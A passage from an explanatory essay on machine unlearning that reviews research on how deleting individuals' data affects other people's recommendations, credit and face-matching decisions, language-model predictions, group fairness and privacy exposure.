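After one random deletion from the Foursquare data, rank-biased overlap (RBO) was between 0.78 and 0.93, depending on the model. It is hard to say how bad that is, because Oh and colleagues put the score for two randomly shuffled lists at about 0.5, but under their formula, with p at 0.9, such lists would score about 0.01 if they had 1,000 items each. The Jaccard score is easier to interpret. *FINEST* (Oh, Ustun and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same researchers, tested the deletion of one interaction in every thousand, rather than just one. The Jaccard score was then between 0.17 and 0.35 on the music and Foursquare data, so roughly three to five of ten recommendations survived.

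A company that checked only its usual accuracy scores would have missed all this. For one of the four models, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.8250 before a random deletion and 0.8241 after it. Each test case scores 1 if the item the user actually chose next is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on, and the mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores. Only that item's position counts, so if Cara's next film is at the top before and after the deletion, the other nine recommendations can all change without affecting the score.

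Oh and colleagues give two reasons for the instability. First, the altered interaction slightly changes one update to the weights, which changes every later update, and the differences grow as training continues. Second, training rewards the model only for ranking the right next item highly, so the order of the other items is left unconstrained.

### The most disruptive deletion

Retraining a model once for every possible deletion would take far too long, so Oh and colleagues estimate which deletion would disrupt the model most. Their method, CASPER, links each interaction to the same user's next interaction and to the next interaction anybody had with the same item. If Ben plays a song on Monday, that play is linked to the next song he plays, on Tuesday, and to the next play of the same song, by Ana on Wednesday. CASPER counts the interactions that can be reached from each interaction by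 following these links, and picks the one with the highest count, which tends to be an early one.

The table gives the RBO on the Foursquare data after the deletion of one interaction.

| Model | Random interaction | A random user's first interaction | CASPER's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| TiSASRec | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| JODIE | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| LatentCross | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.67 |

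LatentCross was the most stable model under random deletion and the least stable under CASPER's targeted deletion. For the LSTM, it hardly mattered which interaction the researchers deleted. Its recommendations probably changed because training magnifies any small disturbance, not because of what the deleted interaction revealed about anyone's taste. People who request deletion don't pick the most disruptive record, so the random-deletion results are closer to what an ordinary request would do, although a real request may cover a person's whole history.

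However the researchers picked the interaction, the lists changed most for the fifth of users whose choices the model already predicted worst. They did not establish why, but a model that has learned little about somebody probably gives many items similar scores. Shifts of 0.03 can put items scored 0.31, 0.30 and 0.29 in any order, but they can't reorder items scored 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2.

### Another good list, or a worse one?

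These datasets are tiny compared with a commercial service's. *FINEST* includes a larger test, on 2.6 million users of the game store Steam, in which RBO was only 0.76 after random changes to about 7,800 interactions, or 0.1% of the total. A large dataset alone evidently doesn't make a recommender stable, but the test doesn't show whether one person could disturb a system that large.

A more serious objection is that recommendation lists change at every retraining anyway. In *Investigating the Robustness of Sequential Recommender Systems Against Training Data Perturbations*, Betello, Siciliano and colleagues (2023) trained each of two models twice on the same data, changing only the random seed. The Jaccard similarity between the top-20 lists from the two runs ranged from 0.08 to 0.57, which means they shared about 3 to 14 of their 20 recommendations, even though nobody had deleted any data.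 Most accuracy scores differed by less than 1%. *From Benchmarks to the Bench* (2026) reports a similar result for a system that matches molecules with the proteins they might act on. Models that differed only in their seed shared about 2 of their top 10 suggestions, and no seed was clearly better at finding true matches.

If the service used a new random seed each time it retrained, Cara's list would probably have changed that week even without Ben's request. By fixing the seed, Oh and colleagues proved that a deletion can change other people's lists, but not that the content of the deleted record mattered.

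The near-identical accuracy scores also suggest that the new lists were, on average, as good as the old ones. Ordinary updates to a recommender seem to do similarly little harm to accuracy. In *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems* (2025), three models retrained with newer data were 99% to 104% as accurate on older test data as before retraining.

An average can still hide worse recommendations for some users. If Cara's taste is closer to Ben's than to Ana's, she spends an evening watching a bad film because his data was deleted. Accuracy scores also don't measure the effects on people who make the items. A musician whose song drops from ninth place to fifteenth loses plays even if listeners are just as happy with the song that replaces it.

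Instability matters more when people act on a single recommendation. Oh and colleagues imagine a system that suggests treatments, where a transcription error in one patient's record changes the advice for another. They argue that if unrelated changes can easily alter a patient's recommendation, perhaps nobody should follow it. Credit models show the same instability, which can turn an approval into a refusal.

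To keep recommendations stable, *FINEST* records a trained model's lists, then fine-tunes the model to reproduce them while randomly altering 1% of the interactions in each round. On the music data, this raised one model's Jaccard score after deletions from 0.28 to 0.66 and slightly improved its accuracy. But this stability can conflict with deletion. If the recorded lists come from a model that learned from Ben's ratings, a new model trained to copy them will keep some of his influence, and Cara will still see film Y partly because of data he withdrew.

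### How services carry out deletions

Recommendation unlearning is unlearning applied to a recommender system. Each interaction involves a user and an item, so removing it affects what the model has learned about both. A request may cover everything a user did, everything involving one item, or a single click.

*ERASE* (Lubitzsch, de Rijke and Schelter, 2026) reports interviews with senior team leaders at European companies whose recommenders serve millions of users. Deletions took effect only when a company next retrained its model. Retraining happened weekly or monthly and could take up to a day. Ben's ratings would therefore shape Cara's recommendations for up to a month after his request. The retraining that removed them would also add everyone else's new activity, so she could not tell what had caused the change in her recommendations.

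A faster way to remove a user's activity would have to finish in minutes to be useful between retrainings. *ERASE* compares seven such methods across nine datasets and finds that most are either too slow or not effective enough to deploy. Several also get worse as removal requests accumulate, which is a problem for a service that receives them continually.

The choice of deletion method can worsen recommendations for the remaining users more than the deletion itself does. After removing 1% of the ratings in MovieLens-1M, a standard film dataset, *Explain, Then Forget* (2026) measures the hit rate, which is the share of test cases in which the right film appeared in the top ten.

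| Version of the model | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 75.2% |
| Retrained from scratch without the data | 74.2% |
| RecEraser | 48.3% |
| GraphEraser | 45.4% |

Losing the data lowered recommendation quality by one percentage point, while the two shortcuts lowered it by another 26 and 29 points. RecEraser divides the data into parts and trains on each separately, so a deletion requires retraining only on the part that contained the record. But the split also separates people whose tastes would have informed each other's recommendations. Because the data is split before any request arrives, users would probably see most of the drop in quality even if nobody ever asked for a deletion.

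Other methods do much less damage. *Learning to Fast Unrank in Collaborative Filtering Recommendation* (2025) lowers the rank of the items concerned and reports accuracy comparable to full retraining. *Obliviate* (2026) passes the deletion on to related users and items, then uses the remaining data to repair the model. It is up to 9% more accurate than earlier methods, even in tests that delete as much as 20% of the data.

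A recommender can stay accurate overall after a removal but get worse for a few users. Some newer recommenders generate an item's code piece by piece, much as a chatbot generates words, and similar products have codes that start the same way. Making one product less likely can therefore affect recommendations of similar products. *Neighborhood-Aware Unlearning for Generative Recommendation* (Lubitzsch, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that removed fake activity promoting one beauty product. With a common unlearning method, overall accuracy was 97% of a retrained model's, but only 87% when the right answer was a product whose code began like the promoted one's. A more forceful removal lowered the 87% to 73% and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. The 87% and 73% figures are uncertain because they come from only 523 test cases. The paper's own method, which protects products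 with similar codes, avoided the loss.

### Items that remain after their users leave

Deletion can also change less than the requester expects. In *TRU*, Zhou, Tam and colleagues (2026) deleted some users' data from an Amazon clothing dataset and retrained two recommenders from scratch. They counted how often items linked to the deleted users appeared in top-20 lists. The count fell by 12.4% in one recommender, from 6,604 to 5,784, and by 18.3% in the other, from 7,404 to 6,048. The deleted users had supplied less than 10% of the activity around most of these items, and the remaining shoppers kept the items popular.

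Zhou and colleagues treat this as a failure of unlearning, and their method ranks such items lower. That seems mistaken if the aim is to delete data, because retraining from scratch satisfies the definition of exact unlearning, and the remaining popularity comes from users who did not request deletion. Suppressing the items would hide suitable clothes from other shoppers, and the sellers would lose customers.

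Some requesters want an item to disappear from their recommendations, but deleting their data may not achieve this. Lubitzsch, Tang and colleagues simulated 12 to 14 users who deleted their interactions with hair-loss products. These products appeared in about 15% of the users' top-10 lists before the deletion and about 16% after full retraining, a difference well within the error margins.

The researchers' method can reduce this exposure by also making similar products less likely to be recommended, but other users may then see fewer of them too. In a test on sports products, the requesters' exposure to an unwanted category was 28% without this step and 11% with it. Other users' exposure fell from 1.4%, the same as in a retrained model, to 0.5%. A filter on the requesters' own accounts would hide the products only from them, but a requester who also wants their data removed would still need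 unlearning.

### Data strikes

One person's deletion mostly reshuffles other people's recommendations, but a large group can deliberately make them worse. In a data strike, users withhold or delete their data together to pressure a company. MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) compares it to a labor strike and mentions leaving a platform or installing privacy tools as ways to take part. Strikers can also keep using the service, which makes joining easier for people who can't afford an alternative.

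In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated strikes on two film datasets, one with a million ratings from 6,040 users and one with 20 million ratings. Strikers deleted all their ratings and got a list ranked by average rating instead of a personalized one. The researchers measured the share of films people had rated 4 or higher that appeared near the top of their lists. On the smaller dataset, this share was 77.4% with full personalization and 1.4 percentage points lower with none.

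A strike by a random 30% of users removed about half of that difference on the smaller dataset and 37% on the larger one. Much of this loss fell on the strikers, who had given up their personal lists. Users who kept their data in the system lost 25.4% of the benefit of personalization on the smaller dataset, but only 4.2% on the larger one, where their loss reached a quarter only once 77% of users had joined the strike. With 20 million ratings, enough people with similar tastes usually remain to replace those who have left.

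The losses were spread less evenly when the strikers had something in common. Using the smaller dataset, Vincent and colleagues made half of a group's members strike and compared the other half's losses with those of everyone outside the group.

| Half of this group strikes | Change in hits for the other half | Change for non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Women | −0.38% | −0.09% |
| Men | −0.71% | −0.64% |
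| Under 18 | −0.27% | −0.03% |
| Horror fans | −0.24% | −0.03% |
| Artists | +0.15% | −0.07% |

Young users who stayed lost nine times as much as older ones, and women who stayed lost four times as much as men. The dataset contains about three times as many ratings from men as from women, so a missing man's ratings are easier to replace. Artists who stayed, however, did slightly better after the strike. The changes are small, but the whole benefit of personalization is also small on this measure. Deletions that come mostly from one group could have a similar effect even if nobody organizes them.

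The strikers are targeting the company, but apart from the strikers themselves, the users who lose most are often people like them, who may share their complaint. A strike by 30% of Netflix's users would have taken about 55 million subscribers, according to Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike*. If the larger dataset is a guide, most of the subscribers who stayed would notice little change. Those with unusual tastes could lose more, because fewer people would be left to supply the ratings their recommendations depend on.

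## Removing one person's record from a credit or face-matching model

Deleting one person's record from a credit model could cause another applicant to be denied a loan, whereas a deletion from a recommender system usually just means another user sees a different film. In *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, Black and Fredrikson (2021) defined this kind of spillover and measured how often it happens when a single record is missing from the training data.

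### Defining leave-one-out unfairness

Leave-one-out unfairness is the most that a person's chance of a particular outcome can change when the developer removes one other person from the training data. Let h be the model trained on everyone, hᵢ the model trained without person i, and x the person whose case the model decides. Then

LUF(x) = max over i and k of |Pr[h(x) = k] − Pr[hᵢ(x) = k]|,

where k is an outcome such as approval. The probabilities come from the random choices in training. Suppose that 70% of training runs on the full data would produce a model that approves a certain applicant. Without Ali's record the figure is 68%, and without Bea's it is 45%. If nobody else's record matters more than Bea's, the applicant's leave-one-out unfairness is 0.25. If the developer fixes every random choice, each probability is 0 or 1, so either some single removal reverses the outcome or none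 does.

Black and Fredrikson use the worst case because an average over all removals could hide a few people whose outcomes are very fragile. An older measure, leave-one-out stability, tracks only how the model's error on a record changes when the developer removes that record. A model can be perfectly stable by this measure even if removing one person's record flips other people's outcomes.

### One man's record and 603 predictions

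The researchers trained small neural networks on Adult, a set of US census records, to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, which they treated as a stand-in for creditworthiness. They also fixed the random choices in training.

One model predicted with 0.87 confidence that a 51-year-old self-employed woman with a bachelor's degree earned more than $50,000. Retraining the model without the record of a 39-year-old man who had an 11th-grade education and worked in the service industry reversed that prediction. The two records have no apparent connection. Removing his record changed 603 predictions in all, about 2% of the dataset.

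To see how common this is, Black and Fredrikson removed 100 records, one at a time, from each dataset except a set of face photographs, from which they removed 50. Every removal changed the prediction for at least one other person. The table shows how many predictions changed at least once. German Credit is a collection of 1,000 people's financial records.

| Data | Predictions changed by at least one removal | Accuracy of the neural network | Accuracy of a linear model |
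|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | about 7% | 75.0% | 74.5% |
| Adult | about 10% | 84.2% | 84.0% |
| Faces | about 77% | 87.0% | 57.9% |

These shares can only understate the worst case, since the researchers tried a small sample of the possible removals. High confidence gave little protection on most of the datasets. More data didn't reliably help either. A model trained on 60,000 clothing images was about as unstable as the one trained on German Credit.

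A linear model, which adds up a weighted score for each feature, was much steadier on the credit and income data when a record was removed. *Leave-one-out Unfairness* attributes this to the model's straight boundary between yes and no, which shifts only slightly when a record is missing and so affects only people who were already close to it. A neural network's boundary can bend anywhere, even far from the missing record. On German Credit and Adult, the linear models were also within half a percentage point of the neural networks' accuracy, so a lender could get much of the stability with little loss of accuracy. This wouldn't work for faces, where the linear model was hardly better than guessing.

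### Face matching

A face-matching model takes two photographs and estimates whether they show the same person. Police forces use such models to compare a suspect's picture with a database, then review the most confident matches. Black and Fredrikson trained one on 13,000 pictures of 1,680 people, then repeated the training 25 times, each time without one randomly chosen person. About 12% of predictions changed between training sets that differed in one image, while accuracy changed by less than 2%.

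In one case, the model had matched two clearly different people with a confidence of 0.84. Removing a third person's picture from the training data lowered the confidence to 0.07, which happened to correct the mistake. Other removals must have introduced mistakes, or accuracy would have risen. If 12 of every 100 predictions change and accuracy moves by no more than two points, five to seven of the 12 go from right to wrong. Someone the old model correctly ruled out could become a suspect because a stranger's photograph was removed from the training set.

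The 12% may be partly an artifact. The training program paired photographs at random as it ran, so two runs could differ for reasons other than the missing picture. When the researchers repeated the test with a fixed list of pairs, about 69% of predictions still changed in at least one of 25 removals. But the list had to be short to fit in memory, and the model trained on it was only 76% accurate. Single pictures evidently matter, but the size of their effect in a more accurate model is uncertain.

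### The same instability in language models

A lender today might fine-tune a language model instead of training a small network, and give it each application as a list of short sentences. *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs* (Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2024) reports doing this 40 times with T0, an older language model, changing only the random seed. On the German Credit dataset, the versions were 71% to 72% accurate on average, but for 17% to 23% of applicants, at least two of the 40 gave different predictions.

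An applicant faces one retraining at a time, so her risk is better estimated by the disagreement between two versions, which averaged 6% to 7%. Hamman and colleagues mention deletion requests as a reason a lender might have to update its model, but did not test any. Their figures show how many decisions could change by chance alone. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports the same problem in medical AI, where small variations in training changed individual patients' predictions even though the models' overall performance was statistically indistinguishable.

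Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, came closer to testing a single record. They trained 32 copies of GPT-2, each with 124 million weights, from scratch. In 24 of them, they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in a batch at one early training step. Each of those 24 had a twin that was identical up to that step and whose training data differed only in that row.

Fifty steps later, a model that had seen one of the inserted passages predicted it slightly better than a model that had seen a different one. By the end of training, the researchers could no longer detect this advantage. Yet the weights of each altered model differed from its twin's by 44% of the distance between two models trained with different seeds. A passage of random characters moved the weights about as far as fluent prose did. The effect of a record's presence on the weights can apparently last long after its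 content has stopped mattering. The altered models behaved much like their twins on Speck and Shepard's broad measures, but the researchers did not compare individual answers, which are what matter to an applicant.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, made a small change to the weights of a small language model partway through training, then continued training on the same data. The effect of this change grew with further training, as it did in the recommender experiments. After 200 steps, 16.2% of the model's benchmark answers had changed, while its average error on other text was nearly the same.

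The effect depended greatly on timing. On one test, 28 of 200 answers changed when the disturbance came at step 2,000, and none changed when it came at step 4,000. In a model with about 1.5 billion weights, only 0.2% to 1.5% of answers changed. Liu and colleagues did not delete any data, but a missing record also starts as a small change to an update, so its effect may depend on when the record would have appeared in training.

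Separating one record's contribution from this noise takes many training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 runs to measure the effect of 50 single removals on a small GPT-2 model, because it repeated every comparison with 50 seeds. Estimates from LoGRA, a method that requires no retraining, agreed only moderately with these measurements, with an average correlation of 0.36.

### Is it unfair because it is arbitrary?

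Black and Fredrikson describe an applicant in reasonable financial health whose car loan depends on whether an unrelated person once applied to the same bank. They argue that such a decision may be unfair because it should rest on consistent criteria that the bank could justify to her, not on chance. The same goes for an arrest based on a face match. US law requires the police to have evidence that the person likely committed the crime, and a match that depends on a stranger's photograph is poor evidence.

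But any rule learned from examples depends on which examples happened to be available. A human loan officer also judges by the cases she has seen. If the census had never reached the 39-year-old man, the model would have made its second prediction about the woman from the start, and nobody would have connected him to it. There is no more reason to treat one version of the data as the right one than the other.

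Black and Fredrikson's own results support this reply. When they changed only the random seed, predictions changed about as often as when they removed one person's record, though somewhat more often on German Credit and less often on Adult. A bank that refused every deletion request would still make arbitrary decisions, because its model would depend on the seed.

I think the reply clears the man, who did the woman no wrong by withdrawing his record, but it doesn't clear the bank.

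Some dependence on other people's records is a normal part of learning from data. If a lender has had few self-employed borrowers and one who defaulted withdraws her data, other self-employed applicants may get better scores because the evidence about self-employed borrowers has changed. But the man's record had no visible bearing on the woman's case. On data like this, a linear model would have been much steadier, with almost the same accuracy.

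A lottery can be a fair way to choose between two equally good applicants if the bank knows it is running one. But a loan officer who sees a confidence of 0.87 has no reason to take a second look, because the case seems clear. The woman's strongest complaint is that the bank would treat a fragile prediction as firm.

### Advice that stops working

Some lenders tell rejected applicants what they would have to change to get the loan. *On the Trade-Off Between Actionable Explanations and the Right to Be Forgotten* (Pawelczyk, Biega and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens to this advice when other people delete their data.

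Methods that tell rejected applicants how to get approved look for a small change that just reaches the approval threshold. Suppose a model gives one point for every $1,000 of income and the lender approves anyone with 50 points. The lender tells an applicant who earns $45,000 to reach $50,000, which takes her a year. During that year, the lender deletes another person's record at that person's request, and the retrained model gives only 0.99 points per $1,000. The applicant now scores 49.5, so the lender rejects her again, along with everyone else who raised their income to exactly $50,000. An applicant who earns $60,000 still qualifies.

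Pawelczyk and colleagues found that deletions could invalidate up to 95% of the advice people received on raising their scores. They put the number of deletions needed at one in the introduction, two in the abstract, and, in the detailed results, about five for a linear model and nine for a model that approximates a very wide neural network. The main tests used law students' grades and data on home equity loans. The advice aimed to lift people to the median score, and it failed if the updated model put them back below it.

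The 95% figure is a worst case, because the researchers searched for the most damaging deletions. Their program tried removing each record, kept the removal that invalidated the most advice, and repeated the process with the remaining records. Random deletions did far less damage. For a linear model, the effect of a removal grows with r / (1 − h), where r is the model's error on the record and h, between 0 and 1, measures how unusual the record is. If the error is 10, the formula gives 10.1 for an ordinary record (h = 0.01) and 50 for a very unusual one (h = 0.8).

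In these worst cases, linear models were more vulnerable than the neural-network approximation, although Black and Fredrikson had found linear models steadier. The two results are compatible because a removal from a linear model mainly affects people close to the decision boundary, which is where the advice puts those who follow it.

Omitting the 15 most influential records from the initial training data reduced the share of invalidated advice by up to 6 percentage points. A lender could also add a margin by advising the applicant to reach $52,000, though she would then have to earn more than the current model requires. Or the lender could promise to honor its advice for a fixed period, in which case it would bear the cost of other people's deletions.

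### Differential privacy as a limit on spillover

A developer can also limit in advance how much any single record matters. Differential privacy is a condition on the training procedure, meant to stop outsiders from working out whether a person's record was in the data. A procedure A satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set Y of possible models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ Y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ Y] + δ.

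The developer chooses ε and δ, and smaller values give a stricter limit. Black and Fredrikson prove that leave-one-out unfairness is then at most e^ε − 1 + δ.

Suppose an applicant's chance of approval is 0.50, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0. If somebody else withdraws a record, her chance of refusal cannot fall below 0.50 / e^0.1, or about 0.452, so her chance of approval can rise to at most 0.548. This is tighter than the limit of about 0.553, or 0.50 × e^0.1, that comes from applying the condition to approval alone. The table gives the tighter range for three values of ε.

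| ε | Lowest chance of approval after one removal | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.452 | 0.548 |
| 1 | 0.184 | 0.816 |
| 8 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |

At an ε of 8, the guarantee provides almost no assurance in her case. Removing a record may still have only a small effect, but the formula no longer ensures it.

Differentially private training adds randomness, which often makes a model less accurate. *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training* (2023) finds that this randomness can also make individual decisions more arbitrary. Differential privacy keeps a stranger's deletion from changing an applicant's chance of approval by much, but it may make her result depend more on luck. If her chance of approval is 0.50, two training runs on the same data will produce different decisions about her half the time.

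The loss of accuracy can also be greatest for small groups. A strict limit protects an applicant from the effects of removing other people's records, but it also keeps the model from learning much from the few people who resemble her. Removing five records is the same as removing one record five times, so five records can change the chance of approval by a factor of at most e^(5ε). Suppose a model trained without any seasonal workers would have a 10% chance of approving one. If the data include five seasonal workers who all repaid their loans, and ε is 0.1, their records can raise that chance to at most 0.10 × e^0.5, or about 16%. With 500 such workers, the limit would be too loose to restrict what the model learns from them.

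### Finding the fragile cases

A lender could instead try to identify unstable decisions and have a person review them. Hamman and colleagues propose a check that needs only one model. It makes many slightly altered copies of an application's numerical representation, averages the model's confidence across them, and then subtracts the average amount by which the copies' confidence differs from the original's. If the original scores 0.90 and three altered copies score 0.95, 0.65 and 0.50, the result is 0.70 − 0.23, or 0.47, which is a warning that the 0.90 is unreliable. On most datasets, this check predicted disagreement between retrained models better than confidence alone, but on German Credit, with 128 training examples, it did no better.

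*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) combines a similar check with averaging over several models. The researchers fine-tuned 100 versions of a language model with different seeds and tested groups of different sizes. In a task that asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, about 40% of a single model's errors escaped human review, compared with about 25% for groups of three and 15% for all 100. Groups of ten achieved most of the improvement. The review can require a lot of human work, since the researchers allowed the share of cases sent to a person to exceed the models' error rate by up to 15 percentage points.

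Banerjee and colleagues varied only the random seed, so their results don't show how well averaging protects against the effects of deletions. A withdrawn record is missing from the training data of every model in the group, and averaging can remove only the part of its effect that varies with the seed. If a group of models trained with the man's record and a group trained without it still gave different results for the 51-year-old woman, a loan officer should decide her application.

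## Deletion requests that come mostly from one group

Deleting one person's data has mostly haphazard effects on other people, but when many similar people delete theirs, the effects can all go in the same direction. Orsingher and colleagues give the example of a model trained on people's photographs and personal details. If most deletion requests come from wealthy older people, the model may start to associate old age with low wealth.

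Suppose the training data contain 100 older people and 100 younger ones, and half of each group are wealthy. Then 25 of the 50 wealthy older people delete their data. Of the 75 older people who remain, 25 are wealthy, or one in three. A model retrained on this data will tend to predict that other older people aren't wealthy, although older people are no poorer than before.

Real requests are probably skewed too. *Group-robust Machine Unlearning* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that wealthier and better-educated people are more likely to request deletion. It also cites a 2019 analysis in which 44.4% of requests about news websites concerned crimes or professional wrongdoing. That analysis predates today's chatbots, so AI companies may receive a different mix.

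### An experiment with 4,000 invented people

To test the effect of skewed requests, Orsingher and colleagues invented 4,000 people, so that no existing model could have learned about them. They generated 450,000 faces, chose 4,000 with a balance of ages, genders and ethnicities, and made ten pictures of each person. They used fixed rules to give each person a name, home, job, salary and other details. They assigned political leanings at random to everyone over 14, so an adult's politics were unrelated to their face.

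The researchers fine-tuned two models that handle images and text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Idefics3-8B, on questions about half of these people. They held out the other half to test what the models predicted about people outside the fine-tuning data.

They measured bias with the demographic parity gap, which compares how often a model gives a certain answer about one group and about everybody else. If Ŷ is the model's answer, y is the answer of interest and A is the person's group, then

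gap = |P(Ŷ = y | A = a) − P(Ŷ = y | A ≠ a)|.

A model that calls 33% of older strangers wealthy and 50% of the others has a gap of 17 percentage points. The gap does not measure whether the answers are right. An accurate model would have one if the two groups differed in wealth, while a model that guessed at random would have none. But in this experiment the researchers assigned politics at random, so a large gap on the question about politics could only be bias.

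The researchers measured bias as this gap between men and other people whose politics the model had to guess. It rose from 4.25 to 30.42 when they retrained Qwen without half of the right-wing men. Retraining is exact unlearning, so the bias did not come from a faulty deletion method.

The gap also grew by more than the data changed. If there were only two political leanings, deleting half of the right-wing men would reduce the right-wing share among the remaining men from a half to a third, or by 17 points. The model may have exaggerated the imbalance because it tends to give whichever answer is more likely, even if only slightly.

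The gap also rose for the other model and when the deleted people were adults with low net worth. The table includes FAUN, a deletion method that Orsingher and colleagues designed to avoid this bias. The last two columns show the share of questions about the deleted people that the model still answered correctly.

| Model and deleted group | Gap before deletion | Gap after retraining | Gap after FAUN | Deleted facts recalled after retraining | Deleted facts recalled after FAUN |
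|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, right-wing men | 4.25 | 30.42 | 0.18 | 17.20% | 34.83% |
| Qwen, adults with low net worth | 4.35 | 17.65 | 7.10 | 17.05% | 41.97% |
| Idefics, right-wing men | 7.08 | 22.00 | 1.02 | 17.94% | 29.78% |
| Idefics, adults with low net worth | 0.78 | 12.99 | 6.35 | 18.38% | 31.97% |

The exact sizes are uncertain because an appendix to the paper swaps the figures for the two groups, so that right-wing men get 17.65 instead of 30.42 on Qwen. The gap rises at least fourfold with either set of figures.

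Retraining did not always increase bias. When the researchers deleted half of the single Asian people, the gap on Qwen rose only from 4.64 to 6.36, and on Idefics it fell from 9.08 to 8.18. On Qwen, the gap was higher after they deleted 10% of this group (9.85) and after they deleted 90% (29.59). Luck in training probably explains some of this unevenness, but the paper gives no error ranges to show how much.

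### Deleting the data without the bias

FAUN works on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a question. It takes a question about someone who has not requested deletion, shifts the activations toward those typical of questions about a deleted person, and trains the model to give the original answer anyway. The model learns to answer questions about the deleted person with somebody else's details.

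If most of the deleted people are right-wing men, their typical activations also reflect what the model associates with right-wing men in general. FAUN therefore excludes the directions in which the deleted people's average activations differ most from everyone's. In the test on right-wing men, the gap was 23.32 without this step and 0.18 with it.

But FAUN deletes less than retraining does. The original Qwen model correctly answered 74.91% of questions about the deleted right-wing men. The retrained model, which had never seen these men, got 17.20% right by guessing. After FAUN, the model got 34.83% right, so requesters got less of the deletion they had asked for while strangers got fairer treatment. The model also answered fewer questions correctly about people who had not asked for deletion, 57.59% compared with 67.63% after retraining.

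A provider that can afford to retrain has a simpler option, which is to give more weight to the remaining members of the group. De Min and colleagues set the weight of each record in group g to

α = (the group's size before deletion) / (its size after deletion),

and the training program then picks records with a probability proportional to their weight. If 50 of 100 people in a group delete their data, it picks each of the other 50 twice as often, and the group's share of training stays the same.

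De Min and colleagues deleted half of the photographs of one group from each of three collections. They then measured the model's accuracy on new photographs of the same group to see how deletion affects people who resemble the requesters.

| Group and task | Original | Retrained | Retrained with new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men: is this person blond? | 40.6% | 34.4% | 41.3% |
| Black people in their twenties: how old is this person? | 71.2% | 58.7% | 69.6% |
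| Waterbirds on land: is this a waterbird? | 56.6% | 49.4% | 51.6% |

These losses barely show in average accuracy. In the age test, ordinary retraining lowered accuracy by 12.5 points for the affected group, but only from 57.2% to 56.5% across all test pictures. Small groups are the most vulnerable. Deleting 90% of the blond men, who made up 0.8% of the celebrity photographs, lowered the model's accuracy on blond men by about 20 points. Deleting the same share of the largest group, women who weren't blond, had little effect on accuracy for that group.

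The new weights restored most or all of the lost accuracy in the two tests on people, but less than a third of it in the bird test. The bird group was so small that deleting half of it left fewer than 30 photographs. Showing the model those photographs twice as often gives it no new information about other birds, and De Min and colleagues think it learned them too specifically.

Reweighting also has two drawbacks that the accuracy figures don't measure. The provider has to know which group every remaining person belongs to, and people may not want a company to record their ethnicity for this purpose. The weights depend on how many people were in the group before the deletion, so a trace of the deleted data remains, although a group total reveals little about any one person.

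### Removing a label is not removing people's data

In *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (Haruna, Dauda and colleagues, 2026), "forgetting" a group means removing its label. The researchers used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to sort celebrity photographs under four labels (young woman, young man, old woman and old man), then removed "young woman". CLIP kept everything it had learned from young women's photographs, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when young women delete their data.

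Without that label, the classifier misclassified every young woman, but its measured accuracy on older women rose by 61 to 71 percentage points, depending on the version of CLIP. In the smallest version, it went from about 26% to 97%. This happened because the classifier had been labeling most older women as young, which it could no longer do.

This higher score doesn't make the label "old woman" more reliable. The test set contains 10,331 young women and 1,916 older ones, so if nearly all the young women are labeled "old woman", more than four in five people with that label will be young. Haruna and colleagues attribute the shift to CLIP's representations of faces, which are more alike for young and older women than for young women and young men. Young women therefore tend to get the wrong age rather than the wrong gender.

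Another method was meant to remove the visual features that distinguish young women from the other groups. It worked poorly, since the smallest version still recognized 64% of young women. It also reduced the classifier's accuracy by 30 points for young men and 34 points for older men.

### When the most exposed people leave

Deletion can also affect the privacy of people who keep their data in a model. Attackers may be able to work out whether someone's record was in the training data, which is called membership inference. If the model was trained on a clinic's patient records, a successful attack reveals that the person was a patient there. Unusual records are the easiest to detect, so the people they describe have the most reason to request deletion.

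In *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022), Carlini, Papernot and colleagues tested what happens to the remaining training data when the most exposed examples are removed. They measured how easily an attacker could tell that each of 50,000 small images had been used in training, removed the 5,000 most exposed and trained new models on the rest. The attack was set to wrongly flag only 1 in 10,000 images as training data. It detected 0.1% of the 45,000 less exposed images before the removal and 0.6% of them afterwards.

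The rate is still low, but it is six times as high for images nobody asked to delete. The name refers to an onion because removing one layer of exposed records exposes another. Removing 5,000 random images had almost no effect on the attack's success, so the increase depended on which records were removed.

The likely reason is that unusual records partly hide others like them. If a clinic's data include three patients over 100 years old and two of them withdraw, the third stands out much more. Carlini and colleagues looked at ten of the images whose exposure had risen most. For each, they removed only the 25 images that seemed to be hiding it, and this produced more than half of the increase seen after removing all 5,000. Adding unrelated strange images did not hide the newly exposed ones again.

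Language models can show a similar effect. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on text that contained real email addresses, then checked which addresses the models would reproduce. Removing some people's addresses and retraining could make a model reproduce other people's. Adding personal information made the models reproduce up to about 7.5 times as much of the information already there. A user can therefore expose someone else either by agreeing to share data or by withdrawing it.

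### Rare records are harder to delete

People who request deletion may themselves get less protection than they expect if their data are unusual. Wei, Li and colleagues studied this in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024), using phone numbers in the emails of Enron, an American energy company. The Houston area code appears 135,307 times in these emails, while the code for Allentown, Pennsylvania, appears once, so a test that deletes randomly chosen emails will almost never include the Allentown number.

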